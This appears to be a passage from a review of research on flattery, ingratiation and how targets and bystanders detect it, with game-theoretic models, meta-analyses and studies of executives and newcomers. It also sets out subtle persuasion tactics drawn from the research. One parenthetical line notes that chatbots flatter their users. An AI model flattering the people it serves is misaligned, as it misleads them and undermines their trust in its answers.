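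*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* reports a field experiment on whether people try to influence the person who evaluates them. The researchers worked with two provincial governments in China and 3,785 civil servants in 788 townships. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary (2022), each civil servant had two supervisors, and the researchers randomly chose one to be the evaluator. They told some civil servants at the start which supervisor it was. The rest found out only at the end, so until then they had to treat both supervisors as equally likely to be the evaluator. The researchers did not tell the supervisors in either case.

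The civil servants tried to influence the particular evaluator, partly by shifting their effort to more important and more observable tasks. This supports the idea that subjective evaluation leads people to direct effort at the evaluator. It is weaker evidence about flattery, since some of what they did to impress the evaluator was real work.

Suspicion can also stop honest people from telling the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who may be honest or may be biased towards one answer. The listener doesn't know which, and the adviser wants her to listen to him again later. Morris's example is a social scientist who isn't racist and concludes that affirmative action is a bad policy, but recommends it anyway for fear of looking racist. By the same logic, an honest person may withhold deserved praise for fear of looking like a flatterer.

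Suppose a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and the adviser's judgement of it is right 75% of the time. The manager thinks there is a 60% chance that he is honest, and she expects a flatterer to praise the plan whatever he thinks. Morris's formulas then give these results:

| What the adviser says | How the plan turns out | Manager's belief that he is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Praises it | Good | Falls from 60% to 53% |
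| Praises it | Bad | Falls from 60% to 27% |
| Criticises it | Either | Rises from 60% to 100% |

Praise lowers the honest adviser's reputation even when he turns out to be right, because a flatterer would have said the same. Telling the manager that her plan is good benefits him now but loses him some of her future trust. If future decisions matter enough to him, he will find fault with good plans. The manager then no longer takes praise at face value, so the flatterer has less to gain from it and more to gain from criticising too. Morris proves that when future decisions are important enough compared with the present one, the adviser's words convey no information.

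When a manager keeps track of who flatters her, flatterers therefore restrain themselves and she learns something about who they are, but honest people may hold back too. Morris found that any of these effects can outweigh the others. In the small model, the employee always praised good meetings. If honest people praise only half of them, the cap falls from 43% to 21%, because there is less honest praise to mask the flattery. The manager hears less flattery, but she also learns less about which of her meetings were good.

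Morris's result depends on the listener knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. If she also suspected some advisers of being habitual critics, criticism would no longer prove honesty, and in a simple version of the model the honest adviser could tell the truth. He would also be more likely to tell the truth if he valued honesty for its own sake, or if the listener could later check what he had observed.

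### Assumptions that evidence has to check

A limit on flattery requires the audience to know roughly how often it hears flattery. In the small model, a manager who recognises less than 43% of it has no protection, even if she reasons perfectly from the estimate she has. The experiments of the 1960s gave participants a speaker's motive, which is a different piece of knowledge. Someone can know that employees have reason to flatter managers and still assume that her own employees mean it. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knows the prosecutor's exact strategy, and few people have anything like that knowledge of a colleague. (A chatbot's user, at least, can be someone who knows that it flatters.)

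The audience must also care whether the praise is true. A lower threshold can represent a manager who enjoys compliments, but some people may want the comfortable belief itself. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models people who get pleasure or distress from thinking about their future and who choose how to interpret and remember news about it. A manager like this has a reason not to work out how much of her praise is honest, and information about the rate of flattery would help her only if she used it.

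Finally, the audience has to be able to punish flattery, if only by withholding the favour. This is difficult because refusing a request is uncomfortable, as Rogers, Sezer and Klein point out about leaders. In the small model, the manager keeps flattery at 43% by granting the favour after only one compliment in ten. If she can bring herself to refuse only three times in four, an employee whose cost is 10 and whose favour is worth 100 has an expected return of 25 each time he flatters her. He therefore does so after every bad meeting, even if she knows exactly what he is doing. Skill makes this worse, because an employee who found flattery so awkward that it cost him 30 would still keep quiet, but one who learned to do it at a cost of 20 would not.

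## Why people who are flattered discount less than people who watch, 1996–2023

Suspicion can limit flattery only if the person being flattered has a fair idea of how much of the praise is honest, and that person may be the worst placed to judge. Jones expected targets of flattery to be more trusting than bystanders, and he and his colleagues compared the two in 1968, but the evidence was still thin in 1982. Since the 1990s, larger bodies of data have suggested that the gap is real, and experimenters have tried to explain it.

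### Gordon's pooled results

In a 1996 meta-analysis, which averaged the results of many studies, Gordon found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people evaluated someone's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked that person. An employee's compliments are therefore more likely to make his manager like him than to convince her that his work is good.

*Political Skills which Increase Income*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Xodarap (2014), summarizes Gordon's results by tactic. Gordon covered 69 studies. The results are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average with ingratiation and the average without it, divided by the standard deviation.

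| Tactic | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 |
| Opinion conformity | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation | 0.15 |
| Several tactics together, or whichever the participant chose | 0.10 |
| Doing favours | 0.05 |

An effect of 0.31 is modest. If you picked one person who had heard flattery and one who hadn't, the first would rate the speaker more highly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. The average for self-presentation combines very different effects, from 0.77 for modesty to −0.17 for self-promotion, which suggests that the naval trainees who described themselves modestly to their superiors chose the more effective approach.

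Ingratiation had less effect when it was more obvious. According to Xodarap, it still had some effect, and people generally appreciated flattery even when they recognised it as sucking up. This agrees with the laboratory work of the 1960s and 1970s, in which a known motive usually reduced the flatterer's gain without eliminating it.

Flattery was the best tactic whether the target ranked above, below or level with the flatterer, and its lead over the other tactics was largest with superiors. High-status people could still be the hardest to ingratiate, because this result only compares tactics. Flattering a boss could work less well than flattering a colleague and still work better than agreeing with the boss or doing her favours.

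The most awkward result is that effects were much larger in laboratories than in workplaces and other field settings, where the average effect was negative. A reader of Xodarap's post suggested that flattery works on strangers who meet once, while people who work together for years detect it and come to resent it. Xodarap replied that the difference between laboratory and field was no longer significant once Gordon accounted for transparency. The reader could still be right, because long acquaintance may be what makes flattery transparent.

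Later meta-analyses report better results for flatterers in the field. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, report that Higgins, Judge and Ferris found in 2003 that ingratiation correlated with work outcomes at 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies. In Peck and Levashina's own analysis of 18 articles, tactics aimed at pleasing the other person, such as praise, agreement and favours, correlated at 0.17 with job interview ratings and 0.25 with job performance ratings. Supervisors usually know the people they rate better than interviewers do, so flattery does not seem to stop working once people know each other.

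However, the job-performance figure is based on only four results covering 4,113 people, so at least one of them must come from a very large sample. The correlation could also run the other way, since an employee may find it easier to be nice to a manager who rates him highly.

Gordon also found that targets judged ingratiators more favourably than observers did. In Peck and Levashina's data on job interviews, applicants' efforts to make a good impression correlated at 0.27 with interviewers' ratings and at 0.11 with observers' ratings, though the range of uncertainty for the observers' figure included zero.

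### What bystanders notice

In *The Slime Effect* (1998), Vonk examined one reason why bystanders judge flatterers harshly. Participants learned how a person treated his superiors and subordinates. They particularly disliked someone who was pleasant to his superiors and unpleasant to his subordinates, and they found him slimy. Being pleasant usually counts in a person's favour, but here his pleasantness to superiors counted against him.

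Their reaction is a reasonable inference. If the employee is charming to everyone, his charm towards the manager reveals little about his motives. If he is charming to her and rude to the receptionist, the obvious difference is that the manager decides on his raise. An observer then has reason to doubt all of his compliments, including those that sounded natural. This is suspicion of the source, rather than suspicion prompted by cues in the compliments.

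A manager flattered by an employee may see only how he treats her, while the receptionist and his colleagues see how he treats everybody. Bystanders in an office may therefore be more suspicious because they are better informed. Better information cannot fully explain the difference, though, since targets in experiments are often more trusting than bystanders who saw exactly the same behaviour.

Workplace research has found a similar split between audiences. Kim (2019) opens a dissertation on ingratiation at work by calling it double-edged, because it helps employees build relationships with their supervisors but often gives onlookers a negative view of it and of them. *‘I disdain the company of flatterers!’*, a study in the journal *Human Relations*, links seeing a colleague ingratiate himself to a tendency to ostracise him. *Stuck between a rock and a hard place* notes that managers who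 flatter upwards tend to get on well with their own bosses, but may lose some of their subordinates' willingness to contribute.

Bystanders are not always hostile. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti tested praise in political speeches, where the speaker's motive is obvious. In their first experiment, 63 Italian students read part of a speech by an invented candidate for a student post. In one version, he told an audience in the readers' own department, "I've always valued the students of this department." In another, he said it to philosophy students. A control group read the speech without the compliment.

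The students liked the candidate most when he praised their own department and least when he praised nobody. Ratings from those who saw him praise the philosophers fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. Neither compliment made the students more suspicious of his motives. In a second experiment the candidate was running for political office and spoke to university students or to farmers. Across the two experiments, praise improved his standing with both the group he praised and the group looking on.

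Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that people who hear someone speak kindly of others attribute some of that kindness to the speaker. The compliment was also a single sentence about a large group, and the bystanders lost nothing by it. A colleague competing for the same raise has more reason to be cynical and is probably more used to being so.

### Vanity, attention and self-image

In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Vonk turned to the people being flattered. She exposed some participants to an ingratiating person, let others watch the same behaviour directed at someone else, and compared their impressions. There were three possible explanations for why targets trust a flatterer more than observers do, each with different consequences for the manager.

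A woman complimented on her meetings may want to believe the praise because it is pleasant to believe, which is the vanity explanation. She may be too busy with the conversation to think about motives, which is one of the reasons Jones gave. Or she may already think well of her meetings, so the compliment sounds accurate.

Vonk favored vanity as the explanation. Her encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* describes the result as a kind of collusion, which Jones had called an "autistic conspiracy", a term that is now jarring. The flatterer gets what he wants, the target is happy to hear good things about herself, and neither has much reason to question the praise.

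Self-image is harder to separate from vanity than it looks, because it can produce the same gap without any wish to feel good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manager thinks 70% of her meetings are good and a colleague thinks 40% are. Both know that the employee praises every good meeting and half of the bad ones. When he says "great meeting", she should be 82% sure that the praise is honest, and the colleague should be only 57% sure. They know the same things about the employee and reason equally well. Their opinions of his sincerity differ only because their opinions of her meetings do. (Vanity may of course be how she arrived at 70%.)

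The interview data give some support to the idea that divided attention makes people discount flattery less. Peck and Levashina had considered that an interviewer, who must ask questions, listen and score the answers at the same time, might be too overloaded to separate charm from competence, or that active listening might instead make her more alert to charm than an observer is. The results fit the first possibility, and a comparison of tactics suggests that vanity was not the only cause.

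| Tactics the applicant used | Interviewer rates him | Observer rates him |
|---|---|---|
| About the interviewer, such as praise and agreement | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| About himself, such as self-promotion | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Interviewers were more impressed than observers when applicants talked up their own records. Vanity cannot easily explain this, because those applicants were not flattering anyone. Something else about being in the conversation must matter, and a good candidate is that interviewers have less attention to spare. But the observer figures rest on only four results each, and the one for self-promotion and similar tactics is so uncertain that the true value could be larger than the interviewers'.

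A shortage of attention cannot explain every case either. Cavazza and Guidetti's students read a passage and had no conversation to manage. Those whose department the candidate praised still liked him more than the control group did, and listed about as many thoughts about the message. The researchers concluded that the students had simply liked him back.

Targets can also discount praise when they would rather not believe it. Gagne, Khan and colleagues (2008), in *When flattery gets you nowhere*, studied people in relationships who received flattering comments from an attractive person other than their partner. Accepting the compliments could threaten the relationship, and people could protect it by attributing the comments to the situation. The researchers did not expect everyone to do this, because it requires overcoming the habits of taking other people's behaviour at face value and accepting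 praise. They found that people with high self-esteem were less inclined to discount the comments and protected their relationships by finding the other person less attractive.

Targets discounted praise when believing it became inconvenient, which favours an explanation based on what people want. The result for people with high self-esteem also supports the self-image account, since they have less reason to find praise surprising. So attention seems to affect whether targets think about the flatterer's motive, while their wishes and self-image seem to affect how much they then discount the praise.

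### Knowing that people persuade

Consumer researchers studied the same problem in salespeople. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright used the term persuasion knowledge for what people learn over a lifetime about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to respond to them. They argued that the meaning of a behaviour changes once a person recognises it as a tactic. A shopper who has noticed that the store assistant admires everything customers try on will hear the next compliment differently, even if the assistant says it in the same way.

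People can use what they know about persuasion only when it comes to mind. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani tested when it does in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000) by comparing people who dealt with a salesperson to people who watched. They reasoned that the person in the conversation is mentally busy and the observer is not. When the salesperson's motive was obvious, both groups used what they knew and judged the salesperson less sincere. When the motive was less obvious, observers still recognized it, but the people in the conversation were less likely to and judged the salesperson more sincere than observers did.

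If Campbell and Kirmani's result carries over to the office, the manager and the bystander will judge a compliment similarly in the week before raises but differently in a month when no raises are due. The result suggests that targets are most suspicious when told what the speaker wants, as participants in the early experiments usually were.

Campbell and Kirmani's targets were busy and were being addressed by the salesperson, while the observers were neither, so comparing the two roles cannot by itself show which difference mattered. The effect of making the motive more obvious is easier to interpret, because it closed the gap between targets and observers without reducing anyone's vanity.

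### Too much suspicion as well as too little

*Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (Main, Dahl and Darke, 2007) reports four experiments in which consumers in shops reacted to a salesperson's flattery more negatively than the situation warranted, whereas the targets described so far were too trusting. The paper calls this a sinister attribution error, a term the psychologist Roderick Kramer used in 1994 for the habit of reading bad intentions into behaviour that doesn't justify it.

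The important comparison was between compliments given before and after a purchase. A shop assistant who praises your choice before you buy is probably trying to make a sale. One who praises it after you have paid has much less to gain, so a careful listener should be less suspicious. Shoppers distrusted the flatterer in both cases. Main and colleagues concluded that some of the suspicion came from deliberate thought about the motive, while some was automatic and arose even when thinking would have removed it.

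The size of the error depends on how much suspicion counts as warranted. A salesperson may still have a motive for complimenting a customer after the sale, such as wanting them to come back or to keep the coat rather than return it. But the automatic part of the reaction does not depend on this, because shoppers who reacted simply to being flattered by a salesperson were not judging how likely a motive was.

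A shopper who judges compliments by a fixed rule can be both too trusting and too suspicious. To take invented figures, suppose she assumes that half of all compliments in shops are insincere, when the true figure is 80% before a sale and 20% after it. She will trust the assistant too much before the sale, when he has most to gain, and too little afterwards, when he has least. Any fixed rule will misjudge some situations in each direction, because it is based on the speaker's role and not on what he stands to gain at that moment.

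People also apply different rules to different speakers. Most adults have dealt with hundreds of salespeople and heard jokes and warnings about them, so the word "salesperson" may be enough to raise suspicion. People have no similar stereotype of a friendly employee, although he may want a raise as much as a shop assistant wants a sale. The manager could therefore distrust a sincere shop assistant and believe an insincere employee. Under a correct rule, she would consider what each of them gains from being liked.

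The salespeople in these experiments would have been trusted more if they had kept quiet. But a salesperson may want more than trust from a customer, and a separate set of experiments measured what shoppers went on to choose.

### When people correct for flattery and it works anyway

In these experiments, published in 2010 as *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tried to make the flattery as easy to dismiss as possible. Students in Hong Kong read a leaflet from a new clothes shop, which said it was contacting them because they were fashionable and stylish. The shop had never met them, had plainly printed the same compliment for everybody, and wanted them to buy clothes.

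Chan and Sengupta then measured the students' opinions of the shop in two ways. Some measures gave them time to think and captured their explicit attitude, the opinion a person gives when asked. Others were designed to capture their implicit attitude, a quick reaction the person has not had a chance to correct. One way to do this is to allow only a few seconds for each answer.

The students rated the shop less favourably when they had time to think than when they reacted quickly. They had seen through the flattery and corrected for it, but the correction did not remove the good first impression the flattery had made.

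This result fits the theory in Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler's *A Model of Dual Attitudes* (2000). On their account, a person who changes her mind may keep the old attitude alongside the new one. The old attitude comes to mind without effort, but retrieving the new one takes time and motivation. The student who has just thought about why the leaflet praises her will give the corrected opinion. If she passes the shop a few days later with her mind on something else, she may remember the pleasant impression without the reasons for distrusting it.

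Chan and Sengupta looked at what students intended and chose after a delay, as well as what they said on the spot. The students' implicit attitudes predicted their later decisions better than their stated attitudes did. In this report's terms, suspicion lowered the students' belief in the praise and their stated opinion of the flatterer more than it lowered the flatterer's influence, so their answers about the shop would have made them seem better protected than they were.

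Finally, the experimenters tested why the good impression lasted. If vanity is the reason, flattery should work best on people who have just been reminded of their faults, and less well on people who already feel good about themselves. To prompt self-criticism, they asked some students to describe something about themselves they wished were different. Others did a self-affirmation exercise, reflecting on a personal quality or value that mattered to them.

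Self-criticism made the students more open to the leaflet and widened the gap between their quick and considered attitudes, while self-affirmation narrowed the gap. Because the researchers assigned the exercises, this is stronger evidence for vanity than a comparison of people who already differ in self-esteem. It also counts against lack of attention as the full explanation, since the students had nothing to distract them from the leaflet and their considered answers show that they had noticed the motive.

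This result seems to conflict with Gagne and colleagues' study of daters, in which people with high self-esteem were less inclined to discount praise. The two results may concern different reactions, since someone who generally thinks well of herself is likely to find a compliment believable, while someone who has just lost confidence will find it more welcome. An employee who praises his manager just after a bad board meeting is relying on her to welcome the compliment, which she may do without quite believing it.

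### How far to trust the implicit measures

Psychologists were more confident in implicit measures of attitudes in 2010 than they are today. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. People who take it twice often get noticeably different scores, with a typical correlation of about 0.5 between the two attempts. The scores usually correlate only weakly with behaviour.

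In 2019 Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues pooled 492 studies that had tried to change people's scores on implicit measures. Many of the procedures changed the scores, at least briefly. But the researchers found little evidence that these changes led to changes in behaviour, the link that would matter most to a flatterer.

Researchers also disagree about whether a quick reaction reveals a separate attitude that the person is unaware of. Adam Hahn and colleagues showed in 2014 that people can predict their own scores on the Implicit Association Test fairly well. The students in Chan and Sengupta's experiments may have had only one opinion of the shop and been at different stages of correcting it. Answers given in five seconds would then show what people think before they allow for the flatterer's motive.

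The modest reading is enough to worry the manager, because she makes many small decisions without allowing for who has been praising her. She would correct for the praise if someone asked, but that correction may play no part in these decisions. The size of the effect on choices remains uncertain. The evidence comes from a handful of experiments by one pair of researchers, in which students played shoppers and had little at stake. Some of it is also correlational. If students who reacted warmly to the shop later chose it, the flattery may have caused both, or they may have liked the sound of the shop for other reasons. The cleanest test would compare the later choices of a large sample of people, some flattered and some not, who were buying something expensive.

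### What watching does to the person who is flattered

If targets discount flattery too little, other people's suspicion might partly make up for it. The manager may enjoy the employee's compliments and still refuse him the raise because she knows how granting it would look. *Too Naïve to Lead* provides the best evidence on how observers judge leaders who reward flattery. Most earlier researchers had asked about the flatterer instead. Rogers and colleagues ran seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in total.

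Their first experiment described a scene at an academic conference to 181 faculty members and doctoral students. A doctoral student looking for a job flatters a senior professor, then asks the professor to read a research statement and put in a good word with the hiring committee. The professor agrees in one version and refuses in the other.

| Observers' ratings | Professor agrees | Professor refuses |
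|---|---|---|
| How naive the professor is (1 to 7) | 2.44 | 1.91 |
| Change in opinion of the professor's competence (−3 to 3) | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Change in opinion of the professor's warmth (−3 to 3) | 1.02 | −0.49 |
| How fair academia is (1 to 7) | 3.17 | 3.89 |

Rogers and colleagues describe the lower competence rating as a drawback of rewarding flattery, but the professor who agreed was rated almost exactly as competent as before. The gap arose because the professor who refused was rated more competent than before, though that professor also seemed colder. Nobody thought either professor very naive, but the researchers point out that people rarely think leaders naive, so even a small difference may matter.

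The damage to academia's reputation is more striking, because the observers generalised from one professor's favour to a whole profession. A laboratory experiment with real stakes produced a similar result. The 164 participants believed they were competing with another person for a $10 bonus, and they read messages in which this rival flattered the experimenter and asked for tips. Participants thought the laboratory less fair when the experimenter gave the tips (4.10 out of 7) than when the experimenter refused (5.17). They were also less willing to sign up for another study with that experimenter. They did not think the experimenter less competent, perhaps because giving useful tips shows that you know the subject.

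Observers seem to object to more than unfairness when a leader rewards flattery. In one study, 802 employed people each imagined their own leader being asked for help with a promotion. The person asking either flattered the leader, was the leader's nephew, described strong qualifications, or simply asked. Leaders who granted a flatterer's request looked much more naive than leaders who refused one (*d* = 0.95). Helping a nephew did not make the leader look naive, since he knew they were related, but it lowered opinions of his competence about as much as rewarding flattery did.

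Whether a leader seems warmer for granting a flatterer's favour depends on how well people know him. The professor and the experimenter were strangers or nearly so, and granting the favour made them seem kinder. But when 124 MBA students described a supervisor they had worked for, those whose supervisors rewarded flattery more thought them more naive and less competent, and no warmer. This is a correlation, and students who disliked a supervisor for other reasons may have more readily remembered favours to flatterers. But in the experiment with imagined requests, a familiar leader also gained no warmth from rewarding flattery.

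In the small economic model, such a penalty could make the manager more careful about rewarding praise. Suppose she gains 100 from granting the favour if the employee's praise is honest and loses 100 if it isn't, so she needs to be 50% sure that it's honest. If observers make her look foolish whenever she rewards praise, and she loses another 20 as a result, she needs to be 60% sure. The highest rate of flattery that still works then falls from 43% to 29% of bad meetings. For a manager who likes compliments enough to be satisfied with 40%, the same penalty would raise the threshold back to 50%. Bystanders can therefore offset a target's vanity without changing how she feels about the praise.

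The penalty also applies to honest praise. Observers cannot see whether the employee meant what he said, and if they assume he didn't, a manager who rewards a sincere admirer looks just as naive as one who rewards a flatterer. She may then keep her distance from anyone who compliments her in public, including people whose work deserves the raise. The penalty has no effect on favours and compliments that nobody else witnesses.

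Rogers and colleagues measured observers' opinions, but not how many leaders anticipate them. Their survey of 105 professionals in Singapore suggests that the risk of being judged by observers does not always deter leaders from rewarding flattery. Of the 72 who had seen a colleague flatter their leader, 39% had also seen the leader grant the flatterer a favour, and most of those favours included a pay rise or bonus, help with a promotion, or both. The same proportion thought their leader did not realise what the compliments were for. The researchers could not count the leaders who had turned a flatterer down because somebody was watching.

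## How skilled human flatterers avoid suspicion, 2006–2025

Most flatterers in the laboratory experiments followed a researcher's script. Real employees can choose their own words and timing, and they have years to learn what their managers like. Since 2006, management researchers have studied people with this freedom, mainly executives seeking a seat on another company's board and new employees seeking their supervisor's goodwill.

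### Tactics that lower suspicion

Ithai Stern and James Westphal interviewed 42 directors of large American companies to find forms of praise and agreement that don't look like attempts to win favour. Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010), an article from Stern's business school, lists seven such forms.

Two tactics disguise the compliment. An employee can ask his manager how she managed to sign such a difficult client. The question takes her success for granted, gives him a reason for speaking other than praise, and keeps her busy thinking of an answer. Or he can say that he doesn't want to embarrass her, but her presentation was excellent. This suggests he expects the praise to be unwelcome, which people don't expect of a flatterer.

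Another tactic is to argue before agreeing. Amble (2010), in *Flattery will get you everywhere*, gives the example of someone who says he didn't see the point at first but is now convinced. A psychology lesson from the publisher JoVE describes a similar method, agreeing on important issues and disagreeing on minor ones. Both rely on the assumption that a flatterer never disagrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager thinks an employee is equally likely to be candid or a yes-man. She expects a candid employee to dispute half of her minor decisions and a yes-man to dispute one in twenty. If he objects to the layout of her slides, she should become 91% sure that he is candid. But he risked little by objecting, because she doesn't care much about the layout. She would be harder to fool if she gave weight only to disagreement that he had reason to be afraid of voicing.

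The employee can also praise the manager to her friends, hoping they pass it on, or learn her opinions from her contacts and express them as his own. If a friend repeats his compliment, she has no obvious reason to think he meant her to hear it. If he agrees with a view she never told him about, they seem to have reached it separately. These tactics reduce suspicion of the source as well as suspicion from cues, since wanting a raise explains praise to her face much better than praise behind her back.

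In the remaining two tactics, the employee first expresses values he knows she holds, or mentions a church or political party they have in common, and only later agrees with her opinions or compliments her. By then his agreement seems to follow from the kind of person he is.

A skilled flatterer also chooses what to praise. JoVE's lesson advises praising people where they want approval but lack full confidence. A simple probability calculation supports this. Suppose the manager knows that the employee praises all of her good work and half of her bad work. If she is already 90% sure that a presentation was good, his compliment should raise her confidence to 95%. If she is only 10% sure, it should raise it to 18%, and she will still think the presentation was bad. If she is 50% sure, it should raise it to 67%. Praise changes her mind most when she is in doubt, which is probably also when she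 most wants to hear it.

### Flattery and board seats

Studies of executives help fill a gap left by the early experiments, because they measure whether the flatterer got what he wanted. For *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, Westphal and Stern (2006) drew 350 companies at random from the Forbes 500, a list of large and mid-sized American firms. In January 2000 they asked senior managers how often in the past year they had complimented their chief executive on a strategic insight, disagreed with him or done him a personal favour, and obtained usable data on 1,012 managers.

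Chief executives often sit on the boards of other companies and recommend people for vacant seats. The researchers therefore looked at who joined those boards over the next two years. They focused on managers who did not yet have a board seat. This left 1,478 pairs, each made up of a manager and a board on which that manager's chief executive sat.

Managers who ingratiated themselves more with the chief executive got more board seats. Compared with an average manager, one who challenged the chief executive one time fewer in the year, complimented him two more times and did him one more favour was 64% more likely to be appointed to a given board. About 9% of manager-board pairings ended in an appointment, so this would raise a typical manager's chance to roughly 15%. In 2002 the researchers asked members of the boards' nominating committees whom the chief executives had recommended. When they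 controlled for these recommendations, ingratiation no longer predicted appointments, so it seems to have worked by winning the recommendation.

The researchers did not assign managers to flatter, so other explanations are possible. They controlled for friendship with the chief executive, how often the two met socially, and the manager's experience. Ingratiation also did not predict appointments to boards that had no link to the chief executive, which counts against the idea that the flatterers were simply more able or ambitious. But a chief executive may have already favoured certain managers, and those managers may have found it easier to be pleasant to him.

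The chief executives knew which managers were pleasant to them. In 416 cases both the manager and the chief executive described the manager's behaviour, and their answers agreed closely (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The results held when Westphal and Stern used only the chief executives' answers. The chief executives may not have thought of this behaviour as ingratiation, but the researchers give two reasons why it might have helped the managers even if they had, neither of which requires the chief executive to believe the praise. Directors tend to expect one another to defer to chief executives, so a manager who defers to his own shows that he would fit in on a board. The researchers also quote Jones, paraphrasing Emerson, who says people love flattery that doesn't deceive them because it shows they are "of importance enough to be courted".

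Stern and Westphal then tested whether subtlety helps. According to their abstract, reprinted in Social Science Space's *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom* (2012), ingratiation was more likely to produce board seats the more it consisted of subtle forms of flattery and agreement. strategy+business' *The Role of Flattery in Boardroom Appointments* reports a sample of 134 chief executives and 765 directors. Someone who gave a particular director two advice-seeking compliments in a year, and twice agreed enthusiastically with that director's opinions, had a 68% better chance of an appointment. This figure isn't comparable with the 64% in the earlier study, which describes different acts. The evidence that skill matters comes from the comparison within the same survey, where subtle ingratiation did better than obvious ingratiation.

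Stern and Westphal also found that executives with a background in politics, law or sales, or from an upper-class family, used subtler methods and had more success with them. Stern attributes this to flattery and agreement being routine in those jobs and social circles. If so, people can learn the skill, although those who are already good at it may also be more likely to go into sales.

The finding about class seems to conflict with the 2006 study, which found that ingratiation helped managers without elite backgrounds more. Perhaps a manager from the right school and club is already assumed to fit in, so he gains less from each compliment even if he delivers it better. Women and ethnic minorities also gained more from ingratiation than white men did when seeking a first board seat. But Westphal and Stern found in 2007 that among people who were already directors, women and minorities got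 less credit for the same behaviour, which Westphal described to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) as a subtle form of discrimination.

### Coming to mean it

Flatterers who use the tactics on Stern and Westphal's list still have to hide that they are exaggerating. Westphal and Guy Shani studied directors who dealt with this by changing their own opinion of the person they flattered. Before meeting a higher-status colleague, these directors focused on what they had in common with the colleague and put their differences out of mind. The University Record, the University of Michigan's newspaper, reports that the directors' liking and admiration for the colleague rose sharply just before the meeting, and that the colleagues then rated them as very likeable.

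People can like someone whose compliments they doubt, so the newspaper goes a little too far in taking the ratings as a sign that the colleagues never felt the conversations were insincere. It is also unclear how much of the preparation was calculated. Westphal, in an article carried by CPA Practice Advisor (2015), said the successful directors seemed to be strategic. A summary for the British Psychological Society leaves open whether they tricked themselves deliberately or by instinct.

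Either way, a flatterer who has talked himself into admiring his manager is harder to detect than one who is pretending. The pretender has to control his face, his timing and what he says to other people, and any slip gives him away. If he has come to admire her, there is no gap between his words and his feelings for her to notice. Of the five conclusions that a target might reach, he wants her to reach "he means it", and he has made it true. Her experience with flatterers won't help her, because she has learned to spot insincerity and he is sincere. He also avoids the discomfort of lying.

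Sincerity helps a flatterer avoid suspicion more than it helps the target judge the praise. In the small economic model, how much the manager believes the praise should depend on how often the employee praises bad meetings, not on whether he means it. An employee who works up his admiration before every meeting will sincerely praise most of them. She would be right to trust his goodwill, but his praise would be a poor guide to her work. She may still suspect him because he wants a raise, however sincere he sounds.

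This last kind of suspicion may do less damage when the target believes the speaker is sincere. Long (2019), in *Tacticality, Authenticity, or Both?*, asked supervisors in two workplace samples how tactical an employee's ingratiation was (for example, a way to get a raise) and how authentic it was (for example, a real wish to be liked). Tactical ingratiation did less harm to trust when supervisors also thought it authentic. In one of the samples, this held for trust in the employee's benevolence and integrity, but not for trust in the employee's ability.

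### Political skill

Management researchers use a broader term, political skill, for what the successful executives had. Kim (2019), in *Sucking-up in Context*, quotes a definition of it as the ability to understand people at work and use that understanding to influence them in ways that serve one's own goals or the organisation's.

In 2007, Darren Treadway and colleagues tested whether employees' political skill changes how supervisors see their flattery. They compared how much ingratiation employees reported using with how much their supervisors reported noticing. Supervisors were less likely to see the behaviour of politically skilled employees as ingratiation. They rated the employees they did see as ingratiating as less cooperative. The same amount of flattery could therefore help one employee and harm another, depending on whether the supervisor recognised it.

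Wang and colleagues list a 2013 study by Wu and colleagues among those in which political skill made ingratiation more effective. They also list it among those in which ingratiation went with lower ratings of performance and chances of promotion. Both findings can hold if ingratiation hurts people who lack political skill. In 2003, Higgins, Judge and Ferris pooled 50 studies and estimated that the correlation between ingratiation and success at work could lie anywhere from −0.28 to 0.74, depending on the circumstances. Differences in political skill may explain this variation.

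This research usually measures political skill by asking people to rate themselves, which is a weakness. People who get on well with their supervisors may conclude that they are good with people, so some of the apparent effect of skill may come from the good relationship.

### The shape of the penalty

Supervisors may punish only the ingratiation they notice. Wang and colleagues examined how that punishment grows. They studied new employees, about whom supervisors had not yet formed a settled opinion. In three studies in China, supervisors rated how much a newcomer ingratiated on a scale from 1 to 7, and the newcomers later rated their relationship with the supervisor.

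| Sample | Pairs of supervisor and newcomer | Average ingratiation noticed | Level at which the relationship was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six companies in northern China | 151 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Managers taking part-time MBAs, and their recruits | 155 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| A large IT company | 206 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

In the last two samples, the average newcomer was past the best level of ingratiation and would probably have done better if their supervisor had noticed less of it.

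In those samples the researchers also asked supervisors why the newcomer behaved this way. Supervisors' belief that he wanted to build a good relationship rose steadily, by about 0.3 points for each extra point of ingratiation. Their belief that he was serving himself did not reliably change with more ingratiation at the lowest levels, but at the highest levels it rose by about 0.9 points for each extra point.

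Supervisors increasingly believed that the newcomer was out for himself, but they still believed that he wanted a good relationship. In a separate survey, Wang and colleagues asked 54 supervisors in Britain and the United States to recall examples of mild and blatant ingratiation. For the mild cases, 78% mentioned relationship building, with or without self-interest. For the blatant cases, 90% mentioned self-interest, with or without relationship building.

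The penalty therefore starts near zero and grows faster as ingratiation becomes more obvious, while the benefit grows at a constant rate. A little flattery helps because supervisors expect newcomers to be pleasant and don't look for another explanation, but beyond some point each additional compliment does more harm than good.

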